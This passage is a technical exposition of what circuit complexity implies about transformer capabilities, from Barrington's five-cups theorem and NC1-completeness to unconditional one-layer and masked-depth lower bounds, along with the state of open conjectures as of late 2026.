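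The theorem doesn't give that length, which could be 50 or a billion. Even a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 might not help much. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity, the recent proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of an $n \times n$ matrix, takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ additions and multiplications. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$, but if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, it exceeds $n^3$ only when $n$ is above 134 million.

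To settle the matter for a given model, theorists would need a concrete bound showing that no circuit of a certain depth and size computes the function on inputs of a certain length. Existing bounds are far too weak. London and Kanade report that the best ones for TC0 circuits of depth $d$ require at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, for some constant $c > 1$. If $c$ were 2, the bound for a circuit of depth ten on a million bits would be about 1.014 million wires. Attention between all pairs of a million positions uses a trillion, so a bound like this can't exclude any transformer. Recent AI-generated mathematics doesn't seem to have produced a strong enough bound either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and, judging by their titles, none separates TC0 from NC1.

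Counting does give a limit for a model of known size. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ possible settings. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits, or about $2^{1.76 \times 10^{13}}$ for $n = 44$, so the model can't compute most functions of 44 bits, whatever its depth. But the argument doesn't identify any of them, and nearly all are random tables that nobody would want to compute. For a problem people care about, the evidence at a given length comes mostly from constructions, which show that some model succeeds, and from experiments.

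### Most inputs and all inputs

Even where a limit applies, it implies only that the model gets at least one input wrong, so the model could still be right on nearly everything it meets. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, such as planning a shortest tour. He therefore treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

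The one-way-street problem can be trivial on typical inputs. For example, if a coin flip decides whether each possible one-way road between 100 towns exists, nearly every town is at most two roads away from every other. A model that always answers "yes" would then be wrong on fewer than one in a trillion maps.

Following the cups doesn't get easier in this way, at least if each step can be any of the 120 rearrangements. Suppose a model is right on 95% of random lists of a certain length, and you need the answer for a particular list $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that it might get wrong. You can disguise the list by adding a random shuffle of the cups after each step and undoing it at the start of the next. If the shuffles are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the disguised steps are

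$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

Every shuffle except the last cancels out, and you can undo the last one. The disguised list is uniformly random, whatever the original was, so the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly. With nine independent disguises and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 3 in 100,000.

Threshold circuits can do the disguising and voting in a constant number of steps. With enough disguises, a single set of shuffles works for every list of a given length, and that set can be built into the circuit. If a fixed-depth transformer stayed 95% accurate on random lists of every length, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size could solve every list exactly. Most complexity theorists think no such circuits exist. If they are right, the limit on this problem applies to typical inputs as well as the worst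 ones.

### Weights as stored advice

The wired-in shuffles are an example of advice, which is information that can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Circuits with arbitrary advice of polynomial length define non-uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which evaluates circuits described in its prompt, can solve any problem in this larger class when given the right advice.

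Weights can also serve as advice if they change with the input length. London and Kanade point out that some theorists allow a different set of weights for each length, while others use the same positional encoding for all lengths. Their model is in between, because it requires that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the weights. They argue that this is closer to practice, since developers often make a model wider when they need a longer context. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, Meta doubled the vector length of its largest model and raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

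But training produced those weights, and it probably needs more than logarithmic memory. The safer upper bound for a series of ever larger trained models is therefore non-uniform TC0, though the uniform bound still covers any single model.

Advice can make a hard problem easy when part of the problem never changes. Deciding whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets is NL-complete when the map is part of the input. But if every question is about the same map of 1,000 towns, the input is only two town numbers, or 20 bits. The million-row table described above can hold every answer, and training can fill it in from examples. Those memorized answers don't help with a new map in the prompt.

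## Problems outside TC0 if standard conjectures hold

Nobody has proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can't follow the five cups, but if they could, they could also solve every other problem in NC1. NL and P both contain NC1. Finding a route through one-way streets is one of the hardest problems in NL, and computing the output of a circuit is one of the hardest in P. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer solves any of these three problems in one pass for inputs of every length.

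### Logic with cups

A list of swaps can carry out logic. Take three cups with a ball at place 1, and two statements $x$ and $y$ that may be true or false. Then follow four instructions:

1. If $x$ is true, swap places 1 and 2.
2. If $y$ is true, swap places 2 and 3.
3. If $x$ is true, swap places 1 and 2.
4. If $y$ is true, swap places 2 and 3.

If both statements are true, the ball goes to place 2, then to 3, stays there for one step, and returns to 2. If only one is true, its two swaps cancel and the ball ends at place 1. The ball therefore ends at place 2 exactly when "$x$ AND $y$" is true.

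In a nested formula such as "($x$ AND $y$) AND ($z$ AND $w$)", each inner AND has to act as an instruction in the outer one. The list for an inner AND rotates all three cups if that AND is true and leaves them where they started otherwise. But two rotations of three cups give the same result in either order, so doing both and then undoing both restores the starting position whether or not the outer AND is true. The method handles one level of ANDs with three cups and two levels with four.

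With five cups it never runs out. Let $A$ shift the cups around the loop 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let $B$ shift them around 1→3→5→4→2→1. The ball starts at place 1.

| Instruction | Both true | Only $x$ true | Only $y$ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $x$, do $A$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| If $y$, do $B$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| If $x$, undo $A$ | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| If $y$, undo $B$ | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When both statements are true, the four moves combine into another loop through all five places, 1→3→2→5→4→1. Otherwise they cancel. The whole list therefore acts like one of the instructions it was built from, moving the cups in a five-place loop if the AND is true and leaving them in place if it is false, so it can go inside a larger AND. Renumbering the places turns any such loop into any other. A NOT takes one extra fixed move that undoes the loop, so that the cups end up in new places only if the statement is false. OR can be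 built from AND and NOT.

Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes at most about a million instructions. A circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ becomes at most $n^{2c}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$. This conversion is the core of Barrington's proof, in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986), that polynomially long lists of instructions acting on a five-state memory can solve exactly the problems in NC1.

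Tracking the cups is therefore NC1-complete. To translate any NC1 problem into cup tracking, a circuit only has to read one input bit for each instruction and write down either that instruction's move or no move. Tracking is just as hard when each move swaps only two cups, because a cycle of five cups can be written as four swaps.

The theorem contradicted a conjecture by Borodin and colleagues that constant-size memory couldn't even compute majority. Five states are enough to tell whether most of a thousand bits are 1, even though you would seem to need a counter that goes up to at least 500. A blog post from Computational Complexity (2008) calls this amazing.

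### Why four cups are easier than five

All the rearrangements of a set of cups form a mathematical group. The sequence "do $A$, do $B$, undo $A$, undo $B$" is a commutator, and it leaves the cups unchanged whenever the order of $A$ and $B$ doesn't matter. Three cups have 6 rearrangements. Their commutators generate only the 3 rotations, and the commutators of those rotations generate only the move that does nothing. For four cups, the numbers are 24, 12, 4 and 1. For five cups, they are 120, then 60 at every later step. A group is solvable if repeatedly taking commutators this way shrinks it to one element, and five is the smallest number of cups whose group of rearrangements isn't solvable.

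Counting is enough to follow a solvable group. With three cups, swapping places $a$ and $b$ takes a ball from place $p$ to place $a+b-p$, if you add or subtract 3 until the result is between 1 and 3. After swaps whose place numbers add up to $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the ball is therefore at

$$t_n - t_{n-1} + t_{n-2} - \dots \pm p.$$

For the four swaps above, starting from place 1, the sum is $5-3+5-3+1 = 5$, which means place 2. A threshold circuit can compute such a sum in constant depth. If the list contains blanks, the sign of each term depends on how many real swaps come after it, so the circuit must count those first. Four cups take one more round of counting. With five cups, the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce don't break down into smaller stages of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal used the same 60 rearrangements to compare depth with width.

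The same test applies to every machine with a fixed number of states. The ways its inputs can move it between states may contain groups. If all of these groups are solvable, a fixed number of counting rounds can track the machine's state, so the task is in TC0. If any is non-solvable, the task is NC1-complete, which requires a machine with at least five states. Many everyday tracking tasks, such as working out whether a light is on after a series of switch presses, are therefore in TC0.

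### Nested true-false formulas

Evaluating Boolean formulas such as "((true AND false) OR NOT false) AND true" is also NC1-complete. Any circuit becomes a formula if you make a separate copy of each gate for every place that uses its output. A depth-10 circuit of two-input gates becomes a formula with at most 1,023 gates, and a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a formula of polynomial size. An algorithm for evaluating formulas can therefore solve every problem in NC1.

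A parallel computer can evaluate a Boolean formula with a thousand nested brackets in fewer than a thousand steps. It picks an inner part that contains roughly half of the formula and evaluates the rest twice, once assuming that this part is true and once assuming that it is false. At the same time, it evaluates the inner part, then keeps the result that matches that part's actual value. It splits each part the same way, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the formula's length.

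*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) found a similar problem in software that estimates what students have learned. In one of its models, a student has mastered a concept if they have mastered most of its prerequisites, which have prerequisites of their own. Suppose nine basic skills come in groups of three, and 1 marks a skill the student has mastered. A student with the pattern 110 110 000 has mastered two of the three groups and therefore the top concept. A student with 111 100 000 also has four skills but has mastered only one group, so the total number of skills doesn't determine whether a student has mastered the top concept.

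Liu and colleagues place this task in NC1 and point out that proving it lies outside TC0 would separate the two classes. Their unconditional limits apply only to threshold circuits without negation, a restriction transformers don't have.

### Routes through one-way streets

The one-way-street problem is NL-complete because a map can represent everything that a program with little memory might do. For example, a program with 50 lines and 20 bits of memory, reading an input of 1,000 characters, has about 52 billion possible situations, each defined by the current line, the contents of the memory and the position in the input. On the map, each situation is a town, with a one-way street to every situation that could come next. If the program is allowed to guess, several streets may leave the same town. The program can answer "yes" exactly when there is a route from its starting situation to one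 where it accepts.

A nondeterministic machine that uses logarithmic space has a number of possible configurations polynomial in the length of the input, and a constant-depth circuit can construct the directed graph of moves between them. The machine accepts if this graph contains a path from the starting configuration to an accepting one. If constant-depth threshold circuits could decide whether a directed graph contains a path between two given vertices, they could therefore solve every problem in NL.

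The standard parallel method doubles the maximum route length in each round. It starts with all pairs of towns connected by a single street. The first round finds all pairs connected by at most two streets by checking every town as a possible midpoint, and the next rounds find routes of up to four and eight streets. Each round needs one level of AND gates to test the midpoints and one level of OR gates to combine the results. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 towns, but the number of rounds grows with the number of towns, and nobody knows a method that keeps it constant.

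### Computing the output of a circuit

The P-complete problem is to compute the output of a circuit from its description and its input bits. The description lists the gates in order, with entries such as "gate 5 is the AND of gates 2 and 4". In a circuit, unlike in a formula, many later gates can use the output of the same gate. A chain of 50 gates in which each gate uses the previous gate's output twice would become a formula with about $10^{15}$ gates.

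Every polynomial-time program can be unrolled into such a circuit. One row of gates represents the computer's memory after one step, the next row after two, and so on. In a simple enough computer, each bit depends on only a few bits of the previous row. A program that runs for $n^2$ steps and uses $n^2$ bits of memory becomes a circuit with about $n^4$ gates, and the circuit's output is the program's answer.

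Combining neighboring steps works for the cups but not here, because a row of 1,000 wires has $2^{1000}$ possible states and a table of what two rows do together would be far too large. Most theorists therefore suspect that this problem is outside even NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of $\log n$. If they're right, a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length can't solve it either.

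Merrill and Sabharwal list other P-complete problems, including whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. They also list solving systems of linear equations, but that is P-complete only if the unknowns must not be negative. Without that restriction, linear systems have fast parallel algorithms.

### What follows for transformers

| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
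| Following five cups, evaluating a formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding a route through one-way streets | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Computing the output of a given circuit | P | TC0 ≠ P |

Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 is enough to show that all of these problems are outside TC0. NL and P both contain NC1, so if a fixed-depth transformer could find routes or compute circuit outputs at every size, TC0 would contain NC1.

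The converse doesn't follow. If TC0 equaled NC1, transformers might be able to follow the cups at any length, but they still couldn't compute circuit outputs unless TC0 also equaled P. The limit on the P-complete problems therefore depends on the safest of the three assumptions.

The uniform version of each conjecture is enough for results about a single model, but results about a series of ever larger trained models require the stronger non-uniform version, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses by default.

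### Why theorists believe TC0 ≠ NC1

Decades of failure to find a constant-depth circuit for the cups are only weak evidence that none exists. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch finds it more compelling that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. Several other popular conjectures have no similar theorem to support them, and three of them failed in October 2026.

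The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 does have such a theorem, proved by Barrington. If a threshold circuit of some fixed depth, say 30, could follow the cups, his translation would give every problem in NC1 a circuit of about the same depth. Since TC0 lies inside NC1, threshold circuits of any constant depth, even a million, could then be compressed to a depth of about 30 with polynomially more gates. This is hard to believe, though perhaps not as hard as a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

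### Why a proof is hard

Researchers haven't yet ruled out that non-uniform TC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list this question as a big open problem. Recent progress mostly concerns circuits with two levels. Nag's *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (September 2026) shows that some such circuits need nearly $n^3$ wires to solve a certain problem.

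Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that a much smaller lower bound, $n^{1.1}$ wires or any other fixed power above 1, would prove TC0 ≠ NC1 if it held at every constant depth. Their argument was similar to this one. Suppose constant-depth circuits with $n^{10}$ wires could follow the cups. You could then split the list into blocks of $n^{1/90}$ moves, use these circuits to reduce each block to one rearrangement, and repeat. After 90 rounds only one rearrangement is left. The depth is still constant, but the total number of wires has dropped to about $n^{1.1}$.

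The best known bounds, which Tell also reports, fall short because their exponent approaches 1 as circuit depth grows, eventually dropping below any fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.1.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* also cites a known obstacle to the usual proof methods as a sign of how difficult the problem is. Most lower-bound proofs find an efficiently testable property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich called these natural proofs. They showed in the 1990s that such a test would break any pseudorandom function that small circuits can compute, because a pseudorandom function must look random to every efficient test. Cryptographers have candidates for pseudorandom functions in TC0. If these are secure, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

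### The situation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted TC0 ≠ NC1, and the November proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day. Both end with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing a problem that differs from every problem a given class can compute. He expects that this is how the proofs avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

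VP ≠ VNP is about algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. In Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow writes that the corresponding result for ordinary circuits would be that polynomial-size circuits with depth proportional to $(\log n)^2$ can't count the solutions of NP problems. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply this. He illustrates the gap by noting that a randomized algorithm can quickly tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the similar question for ordinary circuits is NP-complete even if they have only two levels. The stronger result for ordinary circuits would show that fixed-depth transformers can't do this counting, but it would still leave TC0 ≠ NC1 open.

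P versus NP is open too, and experts disagree about how soon it will be settled. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on December 3 that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson, in a November post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would imply that TC0 doesn't contain all of NP, but wouldn't by itself separate TC0 from NC1 or even from P.

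### What the failed conjectures imply

Theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on $n$ variables, with three variables in each condition. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released an algorithm that takes about

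$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent for a million variables is $0.97n$, hardly better than the $n$ for trying every combination. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis only because the factor in front of $n$ eventually approaches zero. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Researchers had missed a fairly short argument for 27 years.

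*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) disproves two related conjectures by even smaller margins. The first was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps, and the second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ towns takes about $n^3$. The paper gives algorithms with exponents 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first algorithm saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constants.

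Experts were wrong in the other direction about matrix multiplication. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it takes about $n^2$ steps, but OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4. Expert belief in VP ≠ VNP held up, as did belief in the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate certain problems.

These failures are a reason for some caution about TC0 ≠ NC1, but the conjectures that failed made precise claims about running times, so a tiny improvement could refute them. Refuting TC0 ≠ NC1 would require a method for the cups whose number of parallel rounds stays constant as the number of moves $n$ grows. Large tables already bring the number of rounds down to about $\log n/\log\log n$, which is between four and five for a million moves. Even a huge improvement, to $\sqrt{\log\log n}$ rounds, wouldn't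 refute the conjecture, because the number would still grow with $n$.

*Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that five researchers proved in June 2026 that NC contains the problem of pairing $n$ men with $n$ women who are willing to date them. Theorists had known fast parallel algorithms for this problem since the 1980s, but those algorithms needed random bits. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports a similar result from OpenAI in October, that programs with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random bits. Both results remove the need for randomness, but neither gives a constant-depth method or puts a problem that is complete for NC1, NL or P into a smaller class. The matching result shows that a problem can have a fast deterministic parallel algorithm even if nobody finds one for decades, so the lack of a known shortcut is weak evidence that none exists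 unless the problem is also complete for a large class.

Judging by Aaronson's estimates, such surprises should change one's confidence in the broader conjectures only slightly. In his post on VP ≠ VNP, he put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, 95% afterwards, and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Even if TC0 ≠ NC1 were also refuted, the effect on existing models could be small. A circuit for the cups with a depth of 10,000 and $n^{50}$ gates would refute the conjecture, but no 80-layer transformer could use it.

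## Limits proved without any conjecture

Some limits on transformers hold even if TC0 turns out to equal NC1. To prove them, theorists restrict the transformer further, for example by assuming hard attention or allowing only a few narrow layers. Most of the proofs show that too little information about the input reaches the position that has to produce the answer.

### Parity and brackets with hard attention

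Hahn gave the first proof of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). It covers transformers in which each head copies the vector from a single position. With any fixed number of layers, such a model can't determine whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s (parity) or whether all the brackets in a string match.

In a hard-attention model, each vector depends on only a few tokens of any one input, but which tokens those are can change with the input. Hahn fixes a small share of the bits in advance so that the heads ignore almost all the others. For example, a model with one layer and one head might read a string of 100 bits and give its highest possible score to a 1 at position 40. Fixing that bit to 1 makes the head copy from position 40 regardless of the other bits. Flipping bit 7 then changes the parity but not the model's output,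 so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

In a real layer there is a head at every position, and each could give its highest score to a different position. Hahn therefore fixes a small fraction of the bits at random. Suppose the positions are ranked by the highest score a particular head could give them. If a position near the top is fixed at its highest-scoring value, the head never copies from any position ranked below it. If a tenth of the bits are fixed at random, each position has a 5% chance of being fixed at that value, so the probability that none of the top 200 are is $0.95^{200}$, or about 3.5 in 100,000. Fixing a few more bits keeps the lists of different heads from overlapping too much. The Lovász Local Lemma, a theorem from probability, then guarantees that some choice of fixed bits works for every head at once.

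Every vector in the first layer now depends on a constant number of free bits, so the first layer can be treated as a more complicated input layer. Repeating the argument removes the other layers one by one. Afterward, 90% of the bits can still be free while the output depends on only a constant number of them. For brackets, Hahn starts by setting the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")". The middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but nearly all of it has no effect on the output.

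Hao and colleagues later proved that these models stay inside AC0. Parity is known to lie outside AC0, so this gave a second proof that the models cannot compute it. But both proofs depend on hard attention. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, note that two layers of soft attention are enough for parity and for brackets. Even hard attention can handle brackets nested at most $D$ deep, using a construction with $D+1$ layers from *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021).

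Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. If the weights stay fixed, changing one token in a text of length $n$ changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by $n$. The model's confidence about parity therefore falls toward 50% as the text gets longer. Its answers could still all be correct, since a 50.001% probability on the right answer is enough. Hahn explains that a limit on accuracy would be much harder to prove, because showing that softmax transformers can't evaluate every Boolean formula would separate TC0 from NC1.

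### Combining two facts in one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two functions, such as "father of" and "birthday of", if the prompt lists enough people. A question of this kind might state that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, then ask for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. The example comes from a paper on hallucinations, where a language model had answered it wrongly.

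The layer computes the query at the final position from the question alone, before it looks anything up, so the query can depend on "Chopin's father" but not on "Nicolas". The heads therefore have to retrieve a summary of all the birthdays at once. Even "Where was Einstein born?" causes the same problem if the answer has to appear at the question mark, because the query there doesn't contain Einstein's name.

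To measure how much a summary can hold, imagine that Faye has the list of birthdays and Xavier has the rest of the prompt. (Peng and colleagues give the list of fathers to a third person, but she may send Xavier as much as she likes, so only Faye's message matters.) A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into a part from Faye's tokens and a part from Xavier's:

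$$\frac{F + X}{F' + X'}$$

Faye can compute $F$ and $F'$ by herself and send them to Xavier, who does the rest. $F$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $F'$ is a single number. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her whole message has $H(d+1)p$ bits.

If there are $n$ people and $n$ possible birthdays, Faye could have any of $n^n$ lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to tell them all apart. The layer must therefore fail whenever

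$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

In that case, two different lists produce the same message, so Xavier gives a wrong answer for someone whose birthday differs between them. A larger feed-forward block doesn't help, because it only works on what Xavier has already received.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) gives the dimensions of the largest GPT-3 model, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its vectors have 12,288 numbers, and its 96 heads have 128 each. At 16 bits per number, Faye's message is $96 \times 129 \times 16 = 198{,}144$ bits long, so the limit applies only to prompts with more than about 14,350 people. At ten tokens per fact, such a prompt would have about 287,000 tokens, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single layer of GPT-3 answering every such question that fits in its context window.

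Beyond the threshold, the guaranteed errors increase gradually. For random lists, Peng and colleagues prove an error rate of at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3n\log_2 n},$$

which for the same layer is 10% with 20,000 people and 29% with 100,000. It never exceeds one third.

A second layer removes the limit. The first layer brings "Nicolas" to the final position, and the second looks up his birthday. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't work for more than one layer, so it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers gets the birthday of Chopin's father wrong. They suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness.

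The argument counts bits, so it also fails if each number can hold unlimited information. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) extends the one-layer limit to that case using the VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of yes-or-no answers a family of functions can produce. The proof also has to limit the size of the feed-forward block, because a large enough block could compute anything from a prompt packed into one number.

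### Matching pairs and triples

Attention compares positions two at a time, and Sanford and colleagues found a problem that exposes this. Given a list of $N$ numbers, the model must decide for each one whether it adds up to a multiple of $M$ together with one other number from the list. One head with three-dimensional queries and keys can do this. If $M$ is 12, place the numbers on a clock face. Numbers that add up to 12, such as 5 and 7, are mirror images of each other, so if the query reflects its own number, its score with a key is proportional to

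$$\cos\frac{2\pi(x_i+x_j)}{M},$$

which is highest exactly when the two numbers match. An extra blank token attracts the attention if no number does.

With triples, the model must decide whether a number and some pair of others add up to a multiple of $M$. A single layer can do this only if $mpH$ is at least about $N/\log\log N$, where $m$ is the dimension of each head. The proof uses a classic result about communication. If Alice and Bob each have a list of items chosen from the same $n$ possibilities, they must exchange at least $n$ bits in the worst case to find out whether any item is on both lists.

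A layer that could match triples would let Alice and Bob check for a shared item with less communication. Suppose $M = 100$ and the first number is 1. Alice writes $i$ for each item $i$ on her list, and Bob writes $99 - i$ for each item $i$ on his. If item 30 is on both lists, then $1 + 30 + 69 = 100$ and the first number has a match. The items run from 2 to 48 so that no other combination that includes the first number adds up to a multiple of 100. Alice then sends Bob her part of the attention sums for the first position, just as Faye did.

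A layer as wide as GPT-3's has $mpH = 196{,}608$. If the constant in the theorem were 1, the limit would apply only to lists of more than about 850,000 numbers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar one-layer limit for lists that don't contain 0. Including a 0 would make the answer trivial because $0+0+0=0$.

Sanford and colleagues conjecture that triples remain hard for any model with few layers and small width, but they have proved this only for one layer. Two layers can easily handle the restricted lists in their proof. They also doubt that language contains many problems that can't be broken down into pairs. A model can link a subject, a verb and an object by first combining two of them, and the three words are usually close together. Two layers are also enough if two of the three numbers must be neighbors in the list. A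 special attention layer that scores triples instead of pairs solves the original problem, but for 2,048 tokens it would compute 8.6 billion scores instead of 4.2 million.

### One lookup per layer

Chen and colleagues were the first to prove an unconditional limit for softmax transformers with several layers. Their problem is a longer version of the question about Chopin's father, designed so that the model can't do any of the lookups in advance.

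In this example, a parcel passes through a series of depots. The prompt contains a table for each stage, then the parcel's starting point, then a list of codes. Each table gives the parcel's next stop based on its current location and the code for that stage. The table for the last stage comes first, and each table is much larger than the next one in the prompt.

The mask in a language model hides later tokens from each position. The codes come at the end, so no table entry can use them, and the model can't combine two tables ahead of time. Only the final position has the codes. One layer brings it the starting point, and each further layer does one lookup, so $L$ lookups take $L+1$ layers. Each layer needs only one head, and the number of dimensions grows as a power of $\log n$.

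With one layer fewer, a model of this width can't do it. Chen and colleagues proved that a masked transformer with $L$ layers fails at $L$ lookups whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. For any fixed $L$, the width therefore has to grow as a power of the prompt length.

Their proof goes through the layers one at a time. After each layer, there is still a large collection of possible tables for the remaining stages that have all sent the same messages to the later parts of the prompt. This collection exists because each table is much bigger than everything that follows it, so the later parts can receive only a small fraction of its contents. After $L$ layers, the collection still contains two versions of the last table that give different answers, but the final position has received the same information about both.

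It follows that no masked transformer of fixed depth and width, even with softmax attention, can solve all of these problems if the number of tables varies from prompt to prompt. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

In practice, though, the bound is extremely weak. For a model as wide as GPT-3 and $L = 1$, it applies only to prompts of more than $10^{84}$ tokens, which exceeds the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. For $L = 2$, the threshold is about $10^{1355}$ tokens. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem shows only that $Hdp$ must be greater than 1.06. The true requirement could be much higher, but no one has proved that it is.

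### Why the proof needs the mask

An encoder, which is a transformer without a mask, can do these lookups with far fewer layers. Its first layer sends the codes to every position. Later layers then compute, for all table entries in parallel, where a parcel would be after one stage, then two, then four. Chen and colleagues show that $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers are enough, so 64 lookups take 13 layers instead of 65.

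Some other problem might still be hard for encoders, but proving it would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues show this by turning circuits into encoders. The circuits consist of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Threshold gates are one example. If such a circuit has $L$ levels and $s$ wires, an encoder with $6L$ layers and

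$$Hdp = O\big((s/n)^2\big)$$

can compute the same function. A proof that 18-layer encoders need $Hdp$ to be at least $n^{0.2}$ for some problem would therefore show that three-level symmetric circuits need about $n^{1.1}$ wires. Theorists can't yet prove that such circuits need more than a number of wires proportional to $n$, at least for any reasonably explicit problem.

If the same bound were proved for encoders at every fixed depth, and the problem were following the five cups, it would imply that threshold circuits for that problem need $n^{1.1}$ wires at every constant depth. Allender and Koucký showed that this would prove TC0 ≠ NC1.

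The standard technique fails here, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their August 2026 survey. Complexity theorists often fix most of a circuit's inputs at random, much as Hahn did, and show that the gates' outputs no longer depend on the rest. This works for AND gates because a single 0 makes the output 0. But parity is itself a symmetric function, and a parity gate's output still depends on every free input no matter how many others are fixed.

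The conversion assumes that the encoder's weights can differ between positions, which isn't true of real models. Without this assumption, a limit on encoders would follow from known theorems, but Chen and colleagues consider that limit uninteresting because it would only reflect how little information the weights can hold.

### A strict hierarchy of depths

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves a much sharper result about the value of one extra layer. It covers masked softmax transformers that have no positional encodings and round all numbers to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. These transformers can compute exactly what programs in C-RASP can. C-RASP is a small language whose programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts. The number of layers a transformer needs equals the number of levels of nested counting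 in the corresponding program.

The problem that separates the levels is recognizing strings with exactly $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, beginning with a, such as "aabbba" for $k=3$. A program can check for three blocks by testing that the string contains an a, a later b and a still later a, but no b, a, b in that order. Finding each further letter of a pattern takes another level of counting. Yang and colleagues proved that $k$ layers can recognize $k$ blocks but not $k+1$, however wide the model is. A model of this kind with 96 layers, as many as GPT-3 has, could recognize 96 blocks but not 97.

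Like Hahn's proof, the proof by Yang and colleagues removes one layer at a time by fixing part of the input. Each position in a string corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are the number of a's and the number of b's so far. A comparison in the first layer, such as whether there have been at least twice as many a's as b's, draws a line through the plane. Between finitely many lines there are arbitrarily large rectangles that no line crosses. Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string so that the middle stays inside one of these rectangles. Every first-layer comparison then gives the same result throughout the middle, so the layer is useless there. When only one layer is left, it can count the letters in the middle but can't detect their order, so it can't distinguish b's followed by a's from a's followed by b's, although the full string has two more blocks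 in one case than in the other.

They also trained models on a slightly easier version of the task, in which the models read only valid strings and had to mark every place where the string could end. The theory predicts that $k$ layers are enough for $k+2$ blocks but not for $k+3$. The models trained on strings of 201 to 250 letters, and the tests included strings of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if every mark was right.

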